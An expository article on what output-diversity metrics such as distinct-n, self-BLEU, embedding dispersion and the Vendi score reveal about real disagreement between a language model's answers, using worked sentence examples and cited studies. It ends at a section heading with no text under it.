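# What output-diversity metrics can and cannot show about disagreement between a language model's answers

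## What diversity scores measure and what counts as a real difference

A language model writes an answer one small piece of text at a time, drawing each piece at random from a weighted list of options, so asking it the same question twice will usually produce two different texts. A diversity score is a number that summarises how much such texts vary. To get one, a researcher sends the same prompt to a model several times and applies a formula to the collected answers, called the response set. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) defines a diversity metric as a function that takes a set of responses to one input and returns a real number. A model's overall score is the average over many inputs.

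The experiments in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) are typical of current practice. Models answer each of 200 open-ended questions several times. One score is the number of groups left after a classifier merges functionally equivalent answers, divided by the number of answers. Another compares vector representations of the answers pair by pair. Some studies use "diversity" to mean something else. In *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024) take one output for each of many inputs and measure how varied the whole collection is. This is a good way to judge a model's range of vocabulary and syntax, but it doesn't show whether the model would give different answers to the same question.

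If ten answers to a policy question have a diversity score of 0.4, they may recommend several different policies or one policy in ten phrasings, and nobody can tell which from the score alone.

### Why people want such a score

One use of diversity scores is to find out when a model is likely to be wrong. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) treats spread across repeated answers as a warning sign, but counts only differences in the conclusion. A model that might produce either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital" varies only in wording, which has no bearing on whether to trust its answer.

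Diversity scores can also be used to check whether extra samples or extra agents add anything. Many systems generate a batch of candidate solutions and let a verifier pick one, or have several models work on a problem together. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* that performance then depends on the range of the candidates, since a verifier can't find a working proof among ten rewordings of one failed proof. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) raises the same concern about groups of models reading clinical cases, where there is no single correct reading to check answers against.

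Developers also want to detect when a model's outputs become less varied. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) reviews a good deal of research suggesting that this happens when they take a model that has learned from a large body of text and train it further to be helpful or to solve problems. Whether this is bad depends on what has become less varied. A model that has settled on one writing style has lost less than one that used to solve a problem in four ways and now uses only one.

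### Rewording, conclusions and approaches

Tevet and Berant separate form (how to say it) from content (what to say). They show two sets of human-written replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first twenty minutes. In the first set, all five replies mean "not much" in different words. In the second, one reply is that the latecomer missed pretty much everything, another is that they missed nothing, and a third is a question about why they even care. Both sets vary in form, but only the second varies in content.

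Content can be split into a *conclusion*, the answer or position a response ends with, and an *approach*, the reasoning or method used to reach it. A *rewording* changes vocabulary, notation, layout or length but not the conclusion or approach. A *substantive difference* is a difference in conclusion or approach. *Disagreement* is a substantive difference in which the two conclusions cannot both be right.

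Answers can differ without conflicting, so disagreement needs its own term. Two prompts from Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, illustrate this. A model asked to name one Spanish-speaking country may answer Mexico on one run and Peru on the next, and both answers can be right. If the prompt asks for the largest Spanish-speaking country, those answers conflict, and the answer should not vary at all. Jain and colleagues sort prompts into eight categories and define a meaningful difference separately for each: the strategy for a maths problem, the plot or setting for a story, the view taken for a request for advice. A score that applies one definition to every prompt will therefore misjudge some of them.

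"Approach" is hard to define. For mathematics, Lee and colleagues count two correct solutions as different approaches if they diverge meaningfully in the tools (algebra or geometry), in how the solver sets up the problem (an auxiliary function or direct substitution), or in the viewpoint (coordinates or synthetic geometry). This definition depends heavily on how one reads "meaningfully", and their annotators agreed on only four pairs in five. Outside mathematics there is no such checklist. A workable rule of thumb is that two approaches differ if a sensible person could accept one and reject the other.

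Three pairs of sentences illustrate these distinctions and can be scored. The first sentence in each pair is "The city should close the street to cars".

PARAPHRASE pairs it with "Traffic ought to be banned from that road". The only word the two sentences share is "to". A strict reader could object that the second sentence leaves out who should impose the ban, and that traffic includes more than cars. But hardly anyone would read the two sentences as different positions if the question were whether to close the street to cars.

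REVERSAL pairs "The city should close the street to cars" with "The city should not close the street to cars". The second sentence keeps all eight words of the first in order and adds only "not", but the two conclusions cannot both be right.

DIFFERENT REASONS adds a reason to each side: "The city should close the street to cars because fewer people would be hit", and "The city should close the street to cars because shops would sell more". The two sides reach the same conclusion through different approaches. This difference matters because evidence that trade had collapsed on similar streets would defeat the argument about shops but not the one about injuries.

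### What the scores are made of

A *token* is a word, part of a word, or punctuation mark that a language model processes as a single unit. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, so it shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. If every token in a fifty-token answer had a probability of 0.9, the probability of getting exactly that answer would be 0.9 to the fiftieth power, or about half of one percent. Repeated samples are therefore likely to differ in wording even when they all mean the same thing.

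An *n-gram* is a run of n consecutive words. "Close the street" is a 3-gram, and the eight-word starting sentence contains seven 2-grams and six 3-grams.

A *sentence embedding* is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from a sentence. The network is trained to place sentences with similar meanings near one another. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) made the method practical by retraining BERT, an earlier language model whose raw vectors worked poorly for comparing sentences. Much of the appeal was speed. Grouping 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours when BERT had to process every pair, but about five seconds with embeddings.

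*Cosine similarity* is the usual way to compare two embeddings. It is the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths, so it depends only on their directions. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and each length is 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Sentences with opposite meanings do not necessarily have embeddings that point in opposite directions.

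An *entailment model* takes two texts and classifies the relation between them as entailment (if the first is true, so is the second), contradiction, or neutral. The order of the texts matters: "The city should close the street to cars because fewer people would be hit" entails "The city should close the street to cars", but the shorter sentence doesn't entail the longer one because it gives no reason.

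*Entropy* measures how evenly a set of probabilities spreads over its options. The formula is H = −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each option. If five of ten responses favor closing the street and five favor keeping it open, each option has a probability of 0.5. With natural logarithms, the entropy is then −(0.5 × log 0.5 + 0.5 × log 0.5), or 0.69. A nine-to-one split gives 0.33, and unanimity gives 0. The formula doesn't determine which responses belong to the same option, and deciding that is the hard part.

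*Temperature* is a setting that controls how adventurous the sampling is. For each possible next token i the model computes a raw score zᵢ, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In the form that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give, softmax first divides every logit by the temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

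If a model is choosing between two tokens whose logits differ by 2, the more likely token has a probability of 0.88 at temperature T = 1, 0.98 at T = 0.5 and 0.73 at T = 2. The same token is more likely at every temperature, but the other is sampled more often as T rises, and diversity scores tend to rise too.

### From similarity to diversity

Most of these parts compare two texts at a time, while a response set may hold ten. Tevet and Berant give a general recipe for getting from one to the other. Take any symmetric measure of similarity between two texts, apply it to every pair in the set, average the results, and put a minus sign in front:

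D(S) = −(mean of sim(a, b) over all pairs of responses a, b in S)

A set of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so five responses give 10 comparisons and ten give 45. Many papers subtract the mean similarity from 1 instead of negating it, which ranks response sets in the same order. With cosine similarity, subtracting from 1 gives the mean pairwise cosine distance, which *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) and many other papers use. Some scores don't average over pairs, and instead pool the n-grams of the whole set or sort the responses into groups and count the groups.

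The recipe lets diversity scores draw on decades of work on text similarity, but a score built this way also misses any difference that its similarity measure misses. If a measure gives REVERSAL a high similarity, the diversity score built on it will be low for a set of answers that flatly contradict each other, and sampling more answers won't help.

Averaging the distances between responses also hides how the disagreement is distributed. A perfect measure of agreement would return 1 when two responses share a conclusion and 0 when they don't. If ten responses split nine to one, nine of the forty-five pairs disagree, so the mean distance (one minus agreement) is 0.2. A graded measure could give the same mean for ten responses that differ only in style, if every pair were 0.2 apart. *Beyond One Output* (2026) makes this objection to aggregate metrics, arguing that they are useful for overall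 trends but that a single score hides the structure of the outputs from someone who has to judge a particular set.

### The test that every score has to pass

Psychologists and social scientists use the term *construct* for something they want to measure but cannot observe directly. One check on such measurements is *discriminant validity*. According to *Measurement and Fairness* (2019), measurements of one construct should correlate with measurements of another only as far as the two constructs are related. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) gives the example of a tool for measuring depression, which should not measure anxiety instead. Similarly, a diversity score meant to measure substantive differences between answers should not measure differences in wording instead.

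The test is whether a score rises when conclusions or approaches differ and stays the same when only the wording does. Strictly, discriminant validity refers only to the second requirement. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), an audit of software that uses cosine cut-offs to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, applies the term to both requirements, and this wider usage is more convenient.

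| Pair | Wording | Conclusion | Approach | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PARAPHRASE | almost all different | same | none stated | stay near its minimum |
| REVERSAL | one word added | opposite | none stated | rise |
| DIFFERENT REASONS | same except for the reason | same | different | rise if it is meant to track approaches; stay still if it is meant to track conclusions alone |

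A large embedding distance between two texts does not establish that they differ in the construct a researcher wants to measure. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) notes that even in the favorable case where an embedding splits cleanly into one part for the construct and another for everything else, such as topic, style and length, the squared distance between two texts is the sum of the squared distances in the two parts. A large total could therefore come from either part. The title refers to researchers' habit of calling a convenient distance novelty or creativity without checking what affects it.

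Testing whether a diversity score rises when answers differ requires answers that clearly do differ. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices*, the index of dissent did not rise on vignettes written to allow several readings. Nobody had independently validated the labels marking those vignettes as ambiguous, so either the index or the labels could be wrong. A sentence and its negation make a better test because the difference between them is less open to doubt.

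PARAPHRASE and REVERSAL alone are still a lopsided test. Frias explains that people negate a sentence by inserting a word but restate it by replacing most of the words, so in ordinary writing opposites tend to share more wording than restatements do. He measures this overlap as the number of distinct words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either. In his collection, the natural reversals score about 0.72 and the full restatements about 0.06. In the street example, REVERSAL scores 0.88 and PARAPHRASE 0.07. A diversity score that tracked only wording would wrongly rate PARAPHRASE as the bigger difference, yet it would do very well on a collection where opposites were worded differently and restatements similarly. Frias therefore varies wording and decision independently, so that every starting sentence has a close and a distant version of both the same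 decision and the opposite one. The street example needs two more sentences to complete the set. "The city should close the road to cars" agrees in nearly the same words, and "Drivers must keep their access to that road" disagrees in different ones.

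## Word-overlap scores: distinct-n and self-BLEU

The oldest diversity scores still in wide use count words and short phrases. They need no neural network, and anyone can calculate them by hand for a pair of short sentences, so it is easy to see how they treat PARAPHRASE, REVERSAL and DIFFERENT REASONS.

### The formulas

*Distinct-n* is the number of different n-grams in a response set divided by the total number of n-grams:

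distinct-n = different n-grams / all n-grams

The distinct-n score is 1 if no n-gram occurs twice. If a model gives the same answer k times, and that answer contains no repeated n-gram, the score is 1/k. Two such copies score 0.5 and ten score 0.1, so a distinct-n score means little unless the reader knows how many responses were used to calculate it.

Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, introduced the score because chatbots of the time often gave stock replies such as "I don't know". When they trained a standard model on film subtitles, four stock phrases made up 32% of its replies. They had each model write one reply to every message in a test set, then computed the score on the pooled replies. On Twitter messages, the standard model had a distinct-2 of 0.107, and one version of their new method raised it to 0.270.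 The score worked well for that purpose, but it was only later used on several answers to the same question, which is a different task.

In the original distinct-n paper, Li and colleagues tried adding an existing technique for making outputs differ from each other. They noted in a footnote that it increased lexical diversity, which distinct-n measures, but not semantic diversity, and gave "I don't know" and "I haven't a clue" as an example.

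*Bigram Jaccard distance* compares two responses at a time. A bigram is a 2-gram, and the distance is the share of bigrams that the two responses don't have in common:

Jaccard distance = 1 − (bigrams in both responses / bigrams in either response)

For a larger set, one averages the distance over all pairs.

*Self-BLEU* adapts a measure from machine translation. BLEU takes a candidate translation and one or more human reference translations. For each n up to some limit, it computes pₙ, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. It then takes the geometric mean of these shares and multiplies by a penalty if the candidate is shorter than the reference. Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Texygen*, replaced the human references with the model's own outputs. Each output takes a turn as the candidate, with all the others as references, and the average is the self-BLEU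 of the set:

self-BLEU = (1/k) × Σᵢ BLEU(response i, all other responses)

A high self-BLEU means that the outputs resemble each other, so many papers report 1 minus self-BLEU, which is higher for more diverse outputs. Zhu and colleagues wanted to detect text generators that had collapsed into a few very similar sentences. The maximum n-gram length affected how visible this collapse was. Across their six generators, self-BLEU ranged from 0.916 to 0.966 with n-grams up to length 2, and from 0.408 to 0.780 with n-grams up to length 5. Most sentences about similar things share pairs of words, while far fewer share runs of five.

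### The street sentences

In lower case and without punctuation, "the city should close the street to cars" has seven bigrams and its negation has eight. Six bigrams occur in both sentences, so there are nine different bigrams out of fifteen, and REVERSAL has a distinct-2 of 9/15, or 0.60. The two sentences of DIFFERENT REASONS have 25 bigrams, of which 17 are different, for a score of 0.68. PARAPHRASE has no repeated bigrams and scores the maximum of 1.00.

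The table adds the two sentences that complete the set, each paired with the same starting sentence. Self-BLEU here counts single words and bigrams.

| Pair | Conclusion | distinct-2 | Bigram Jaccard distance | 1 − self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVERSAL | opposite | 9/15 = 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| "The city should close the road to cars" | same | 9/14 = 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.21 |
| DIFFERENT REASONS | same, by another approach | 17/25 = 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
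| PARAPHRASE | same | 14/14 = 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Drivers must keep their access to that road" | opposite | 14/14 = 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

REVERSAL, the most substantive difference, ranks last on all three scores. By these scores, swapping "street" for "road" is a bigger change than reversing the decision. Changing the wording from close to distant raises distinct-2 by 0.36 when the decision stays the same and by 0.40 when it is reversed. Reversing the decision lowers distinct-2 by 0.04 when the wording is close and doesn't change it when the wording is distant.

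The agreement between the columns is unsurprising. For two responses that repeat no bigram internally, the Jaccard distance equals 2 − 1/(distinct-2), so the two scores always rank such pairs in the same order. A paper that reports several word-overlap scores therefore provides only slightly more evidence than a paper that reports one.

REVERSAL scores so low because of the habit that Frias describes, of negating a sentence by adding a word. Inserting one word into the middle of a sentence breaks one bigram and creates two. If the sentence has m words and repeats no bigram, the pair's distinct-2 is

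(m + 1) / (2m − 1)

which is 0.60 for eight words. For a hundred-word answer it is 0.51, when two exact copies would score 0.50. The longer the answer, the less a "not" counts. A thorough restatement, on the other hand, can reach 1.00 at any length.

Choosing a different n doesn't help. Distinct-1, which counts single words, gives REVERSAL 0.47, DIFFERENT REASONS 0.59 and PARAPHRASE 0.88. Changing the denominator doesn't help either, and differences in denominator make published scores hard to compare. Li and colleagues divided the number of different bigrams by the total number of words, while later papers usually divide by the total number of bigrams. With the original denominator, REVERSAL scores 9/17, or 0.53.

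### The length problem and its correction

Li and colleagues divided by the total number of words so that long replies wouldn't score highly just for being long. But this overcorrects, and longer texts tend to score lower because common words repeat. Each further "the" adds to the total without adding to the number of different words. Liu, Sabour and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* that psychologists who used the same ratio to study children's speech had already found that the more a child said, the lower the child's score.

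To isolate the effect of length, Liu and colleagues built sets of 2,000 sentences at a range of lengths. They took some from film subtitles and generated others by drawing words from a fixed artificial distribution. In the artificial sets, only the length changed, and distinct-1 still fell sharply as the sentences got longer. A developer can therefore make a model look more diverse than others just by making it write less.

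Their correction, *expectation-adjusted distinct*, replaces the total number of words with the number of different words one would expect to see by chance. Suppose someone draws C words at random from a vocabulary of V equally likely words. The probability that a particular word never comes up is ((V − 1)/V)^C, so the expected number of different words is V times one minus that. If the text has N different words, the score is

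EAD = N / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^C])

The researchers tested the corrected score on ten dialogue systems, with crowdworkers rating the diversity of groups of 15 replies from each. The correction raised the score's rank correlation with these ratings from 0.42 to 0.62 on everyday conversations and from 0.62 to 0.65 on film subtitles. Two systems had the same uncorrected score on the everyday conversations, but one wrote replies about a word longer on average. That system got the higher corrected score, and the crowdworkers also rated it more diverse. Ten systems is a small sample, though, so the correlation can change a good deal when two of them swap places in a ranking.

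The formula changes the score much less for a handful of answers to one question than for the large sets that needed correcting. With the 30,522-token vocabulary that Liu and colleagues used in their length experiment, 20,000 words drawn at random with equal probability should include about 14,700 different ones, so the denominator shrinks by more than a quarter. Ten answers of 100 words each total 1,000 words, of which about 984 should be different, so the correction is under 2%. A larger vocabulary makes it even smaller. But real answers of that length repeat "the" and "of" constantly, because words are far from equally likely.

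Liu and colleagues acknowledge that equal likelihood is an idealisation. Their score still fell with length on Twitter posts, and they advise checking how it behaves on the text in question before using it. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the score as robust and independent of length, which goes further than the original evidence. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* applies the score to response sets of the kind discussed here, taking V from the model's own tokenizer and averaging the results for n from 1 to 5. Because the score can still fall with length, such an average is best read alongside the lengths of the answers.

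Even with its adjustment for length, the score still only counts which words occur. The correction is too small to show on the street sentences, where REVERSAL stays at 0.60 and PARAPHRASE at 1.00.

### Tevet and Berant's content test

Five invented pairs can show that a score may fail, but not how often it fails on text that people write. In the founding experiment on that question, the *content test*, Tevet and Berant had people write response sets whose variety of content was known in advance, then checked whether each score reflected it.

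Crowdworkers saw a prompt and wrote five responses that were as different as possible in content and structure. They then chose one of the five and rephrased it five times, keeping the content and changing the form. The instructions encouraged them to vary their words in both cases. The three tasks were ending a four-sentence story, replying to a Reddit comment, and continuing a three-word prompt from film dialogue. Each task produced 200 sets, half with different content and half with the same content rephrased.

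Other workers rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, with ten ratings per set. For each score, and for the average human rating, the researchers found the cut-off that best separated the two kinds of set and reported the share of sets that fell on the correct side. Guessing would give 0.50. They chose and tested each cut-off on the same sets, so each figure is the highest accuracy that any cut-off could give on those sets.

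| | Story endings | Dialogue replies | Three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| distinct-n, averaged over n = 1 to 5 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Sentence-BERT, cosine distance | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Human raters | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Distinct-n misclassified about one set in three on two of the three tasks. It follows changes in sampling temperature more closely than human raters do, so it responds mainly to something other than content. This is partly because people who try to vary their wording repeat so little that differences in content can barely change a word-overlap score. In the example about the latecomer who asks what they missed, the five replies that all mean "not much" have 15 bigrams, of which only "it was" occurs twice. Their distinct-2 is 14/15, or 0.93, compared with 1.00 for the replies that differ in content.

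The human figures need some care too. On dialogue replies, human ratings reached only 0.81, barely above the embedding score. Tevet and Berant also asked raters about form alone. Both kinds of set were supposed to vary equally in form, so these ratings should not have distinguished between them. They were weak on story endings and three-word prompts, at 0.65 and 0.68, but reached 0.79 on dialogue. Either the wording of the dialogue sets did differ between the two kinds, or the raters couldn't judge form separately from content. Tevet and Berant think people don't rate separate aspects of diversity well.

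A score can do fairly well on Tevet and Berant's test by measuring differences in wording alone, which would explain why distinct-n did better than chance. Someone who writes five different endings to a story will need different words for the new people, objects and events, while someone who rephrases one ending will tend to keep its nouns. Tevet and Berant call it "almost impossible" to vary content without changing form.

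To remove this clue, they first gathered 6,000 response sets in the same way and called them McDiv. Then they sorted the sets by distinct-n, cut the list into groups of 40 with similar scores, and drew equal numbers of high-content and low-content sets from each group. A group with 35 of one kind and 5 of the other could contribute at most 5 of each. This left a harder collection of 3,000 sets, called McDiv nuggets, in which the distinct-n score does not help predict whether a set is high-content or low-content.

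Distinct-n scored 0.49 on the nuggets for all three tasks, as the researchers' selection method guaranteed. Human raters still reached 0.90, 0.85 and 0.94 on a random sample, so people could easily see the differences in content without the wording clue. Sentence-BERT scored 0.80, 0.76 and 0.85, five to seven points lower than on the full collection. BERTScore, which matches the words of two sentences by their vectors, fell to about 0.65 on every task. The neural scores' apparent sensitivity to meaning was therefore partly sensitivity to wording.

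Another gap in the content test is that a score could pass it and still miss contradictions between answers. The workers had to vary their content, but they could do so by changing the subject or the mood. For example, "Why do you even care?" differs in content from "Nothing, really" but doesn't contradict it.

### A later test, with a language model as the rater

The neural scores in the content test date from 2021 at the latest, and embedding models have changed a lot since. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (Zhang, Peng and Bollegala, 2025) provides a more recent comparison. In its main task, a model receives a few words, such as "walk", "dog", "take", "park" and "couple", and must write sensible sentences that use all of them.

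Three language models wrote sets of four sentences. The researchers then made less diverse versions by replacing some sentences with paraphrases of others. They also made corrupted versions, some with grammatical but absurd sentences and some with the nouns or all the words shuffled. GPT-4o rated the diversity of each set from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged five ratings per set. They paired fluent sets only with fluent sets and corrupted sets only with corrupted sets, and dropped pairs whose ratings differed by less than half a point. This left 1,414 to 1,916 pairs for each writing model. A diversity score was correct on a pair if it ranked the two sets in the same order as GPT-4o did, so guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

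One of their comparisons changes only the measure of similarity. The *Vendi Score* converts a table of the similarities between all pairs of sentences into an effective number of different sentences, and it can use any similarity measure. With n-gram overlap, it agreed with GPT-4o on 49% to 58% of pairs, depending on the writing model. With sentence embeddings, it agreed on 73% to 81%. Self-BLEU, counting n-grams up to length 3, agreed on 48% to 53%, and distinct-4 agreed on 62% to 69%.

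These totals hide a large split between fluent and corrupted text. The ranges below cover the three writing models.

| | Fluent sets | Corrupted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − self-BLEU, up to 3-grams | 67–74% | 28–40% |
| distinct-4 | 56–62% | 66–79% |
| Mean cosine distance between embeddings | 72–74% | 70–87% |
| Vendi Score with embeddings | 72–80% | 70–88% |

On corrupted text, self-BLEU did much worse than chance. Shuffling the words of a sentence destroys nearly all its longer n-grams, so self-BLEU gives the result a high diversity score, whereas Zhang and colleagues had told GPT-4o not to count nonsense as diversity. On fluent text, self-BLEU performed fairly well. For sentences written by GPT-4-turbo, it scored slightly higher than the mean embedding distance, at 73.5% against 72.3%.

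Word-overlap scores probably look better on this task than they would on others. Every sentence has to contain the same three to five words, so a paraphrase cannot replace most of its vocabulary as PARAPHRASE does. Even so, self-BLEU ranks the two sets in the researchers' opening example wrongly. One set includes a couple who take their dog to the park and a couple who go without it. The other only reorders one sentence and switches between morning and evening. One minus self-BLEU, where higher means more diverse, is 0.49 for the first set and 0.59 for the second.

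The gap between word-overlap and embedding scores was smaller in two other datasets. When models had to explain why a statement like "A shark interviews a fish" makes no sense, word-overlap scores agreed with GPT-4o on 74% to 77% of pairs and embedding scores on 76% to 77%. When models had to describe different relations between two concepts, word-overlap scores agreed with GPT-4o on 59% to 62% of pairs and embedding scores on 67% to 68%.

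How much these results show depends on the accuracy of GPT-4o's ratings, because no person labelled the actual test pairs. Five trained annotators checked 70 pairs, and GPT-4o agreed with an annotator 80.6% of the time on average. The annotators agreed only moderately with each other, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). If GPT-4o matches people on 80% of pairs and a score matches GPT-4o on 80%, the score could match people on anywhere from 60% to 100% of pairs, depending on how many of the errors fall on the same pairs.

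The 70 pairs that people checked were also all fluent, so the most dramatic results, those for corrupted text, have no human check. Those results also partly measure whether a score agrees with the instruction GPT-4o received about nonsense. The rating criteria included variety of wording as well as content. The study is good evidence that embedding scores match a language model's overall diversity ratings better than n-gram scores do, but weaker evidence about which of them tracks content.

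### When word overlap is useful

Researchers have decent reasons to keep reporting these scores. Counting n-grams in ten answers takes no noticeable time and costs nothing. The result doesn't depend on the version of a neural network, so another person can reproduce it exactly years later if the paper states n, the denominator, the number of responses and how it handled capitals and punctuation. Self-BLEU is slower because, as Liu and colleagues note, its running time grows with the square of the number of texts. This isn't a problem for ten answers, but it is for a test set of thousands.

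Word overlap is best at detecting verbatim repetition. If ten answers have a distinct-2 of 0.10 and none of them repeats a word pair, they are copies with the same conclusion and reasoning. No neural score gives a firmer guarantee of agreement. If the score is slightly above 0.10, the answers probably still agree, because content seldom changes without some change in wording, but a single "not", name or number may make them disagree. A person can check near-copies quickly because they differ in so few words.

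A high diversity score based on word overlap does not show that answers differ in meaning. For example, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, generate text by switching, word by word, between a language model and a version of it further trained to follow instructions, aiming to combine the variety of the first with the quality of the second. As a check, they included a version that switches at random. For each method, they computed its share of the best available trade-offs between diversity and quality. When they measured diversity by word overlap, random switching had 26% of these trade-offs, close to the 31% of their best method. It had none when they used semantic entropy, which merges answers that mean the same before measuring their spread.

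Distinct-n is also useful for testing other scores, and Tevet and Berant used it this way. A researcher who claims that a new score measures content can gather response sets with the same distinct-n and check whether the score still separates those that differ in content from those that don't. If it no longer does, it was probably measuring wording.

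## Embedding dispersion and opposite statements in similar words

A score based on sentence embeddings can, in principle, show that two sentences are equivalent even if they share no words, which n-gram counts cannot do. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 21 such scores and describes the average distance between pairs as the most common.

### Mean pairwise cosine distance

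An encoder (the neural network that computes embeddings) first turns each of the n responses into a vector eᵢ. The cosine distance between two responses is dᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), and the score is the average over all pairs:

embedding dispersion = (2 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ dᵢⱼ, summing over all pairs i < j

If three responses have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the dispersion is 0.2. A set of identical responses has a dispersion of 0.

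A dispersion score means little unless the encoder is named. Cao (2025, *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*) looked at pairs of sentences that people had rated as almost entirely dissimilar. Most encoders gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, but the E5 family gave them between 0.6 and 1. With an E5 encoder, even a set of nearly unrelated texts would rarely have a dispersion above 0.4. The scale also varies between papers. Guo and colleagues halve every distance so that the result lies between 0 and 1, which would turn the 0.2 above into 0.1.

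### The Vendi score and the log-determinant

Two other scores use the same cosines but measure the response set as a whole. Both are computed from the similarity matrix K, whose entry in row i and column j is the cosine between responses i and j, with 1s on the diagonal.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed their idea from ecology, where the effective number of species in a forest depends on how evenly the trees are spread across species. They divide K by n and take the eigenvalues λᵢ of the result, which describe how the embeddings are distributed over n perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so the entropy formula applies to them as it does to probabilities:

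Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The Vendi score of n responses is 1 if they all have the same embedding and n if their embeddings are all at right angles to each other. For two responses with cosine similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. A cosine of 0.96 gives eigenvalues of 0.98 and 0.02 and a Vendi score of 1.10, so the two responses count as 1.10 different ones.

Friedman and Dieng's main criticism of average distance is that it levels off as the number of groups grows. In a large sample split evenly between m unrelated groups, the average distance is about 1 − 1/m. Going from two groups to four raises it from 0.5 to 0.75, but going from four to eight raises it only to 0.875, while the Vendi score doubles both times.

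*Log-determinant diversity* measures volume. The determinant of K is the squared volume of the box-like shape whose edges are the embeddings. For two responses it is 1 − s², the squared area of a parallelogram that gets flatter as the vectors line up. Su and colleagues give the score as

log-determinant diversity = log det(K + εI)

where I is the identity matrix and ε is a very small number, here 0.000001. Without ε, a single duplicate would make the determinant 0 and its logarithm minus infinity, however varied the other responses were. *A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) uses the determinant to favour varied sets of outputs, and *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) uses it to measure how varied a model's outputs are.

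Neither score identifies the one answer that disagrees. The table gives both scores for the two earlier sets of ten responses, each with a mean distance of 0.2. One set contains a single response that disagrees with the rest, while the other varies only in style.

| Ten responses | Mean distance | Vendi score | Log-determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine identical, one dissenter | 0.20 | 1.38 | −108.3 |
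| All agree, every pair 0.2 apart in style | 0.20 | 2.38 | −12.4 |

The Vendi score and the log-determinant do differ between the two sets, but both indicate that the stylistic set is more diverse. This is reasonable for measuring how many different texts there are, but it would mislead someone looking for disagreement.

Su and colleagues advise against using mean pairwise distance at all. They built sequences of five datasets in which only one thing increased, such as the number of topics, and checked whether each score ordered them correctly. On sentences from Wikipedia, the average rank correlation was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for the best score, which builds a graph from the embeddings. Mean distance did worse than both. Log-determinant diversity ordered simulated datasets perfectly by the distance between categories, but its correlation was only 0.24 on the same task with real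 text. However, each dataset held 10,000 sentences, and the categories were Wikipedia topics. Ten answers to one question mostly share a topic, and the benchmark doesn't test whether a score can separate opposite claims about it.

### Why topic, style, format and length affect the distance

Developers train an encoder on pairs of texts that belong together, adjusting it until those pairs lie close and other pairs lie further apart. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that similarity therefore depends on the training pairs. An encoder trained for search has to put a question near its correct answer, while one trained on paraphrases may not. Search training also does little to separate an article for closing a street from an article against it, since both are good results for the same query.

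The human ratings that researchers use to check encoders have a similar bias. On the scale that Cao describes, 0 means that two sentences are on different topics, 0.2 that they share a topic, and 0.6 that they are roughly equivalent but differ in some important information. The scale has no obvious score for a sentence and its negation.

Writing style can also affect the distance between embeddings, and with some encoders the distance reflects little else. When Su and colleagues repeated their Wikipedia test with an encoder trained to recognise writing style, the diversity scores no longer tracked topics. Ordinary encoders capture both style and content, and the user seldom knows how much each contributes to the distance.

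Shared formatting can make texts look more alike than they are. In *D5P4* (2026), which concerns a different kind of text generator, every sequence had the same start and end markers, which raised the cosine similarity between all of them. Headings and bullet points might have a similar effect on a model's answers, though that experiment didn't test them.

Nastase and Merlo (2025), in *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces*, note that individual dimensions of an embedding can encode simple facts such as sentence length, while weighted combinations of dimensions encode grammatical information. Cosine gives no dimension special weight, so differences in length can affect the distance between answers. They also computed two different vectors for each sentence from the same network. In two of their four networks, these vectors were almost at right angles but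 did about equally well on tests of grammar and meaning, so a large distance needn't mean that two vectors hold different information. These were general-purpose networks without the extra training that sentence encoders get, so the finding may only partly apply to sentence encoders.

Length also affects the embedding because encoders cut off any text beyond their maximum input length. If a long answer gives its recommendation in the last paragraph, the embedding may not reflect it.

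Guo and colleagues warn that noisy or irrelevant text can also score as semantically diverse, and they recommend checking basic quality before measuring diversity.

### Frias's two-by-two audit

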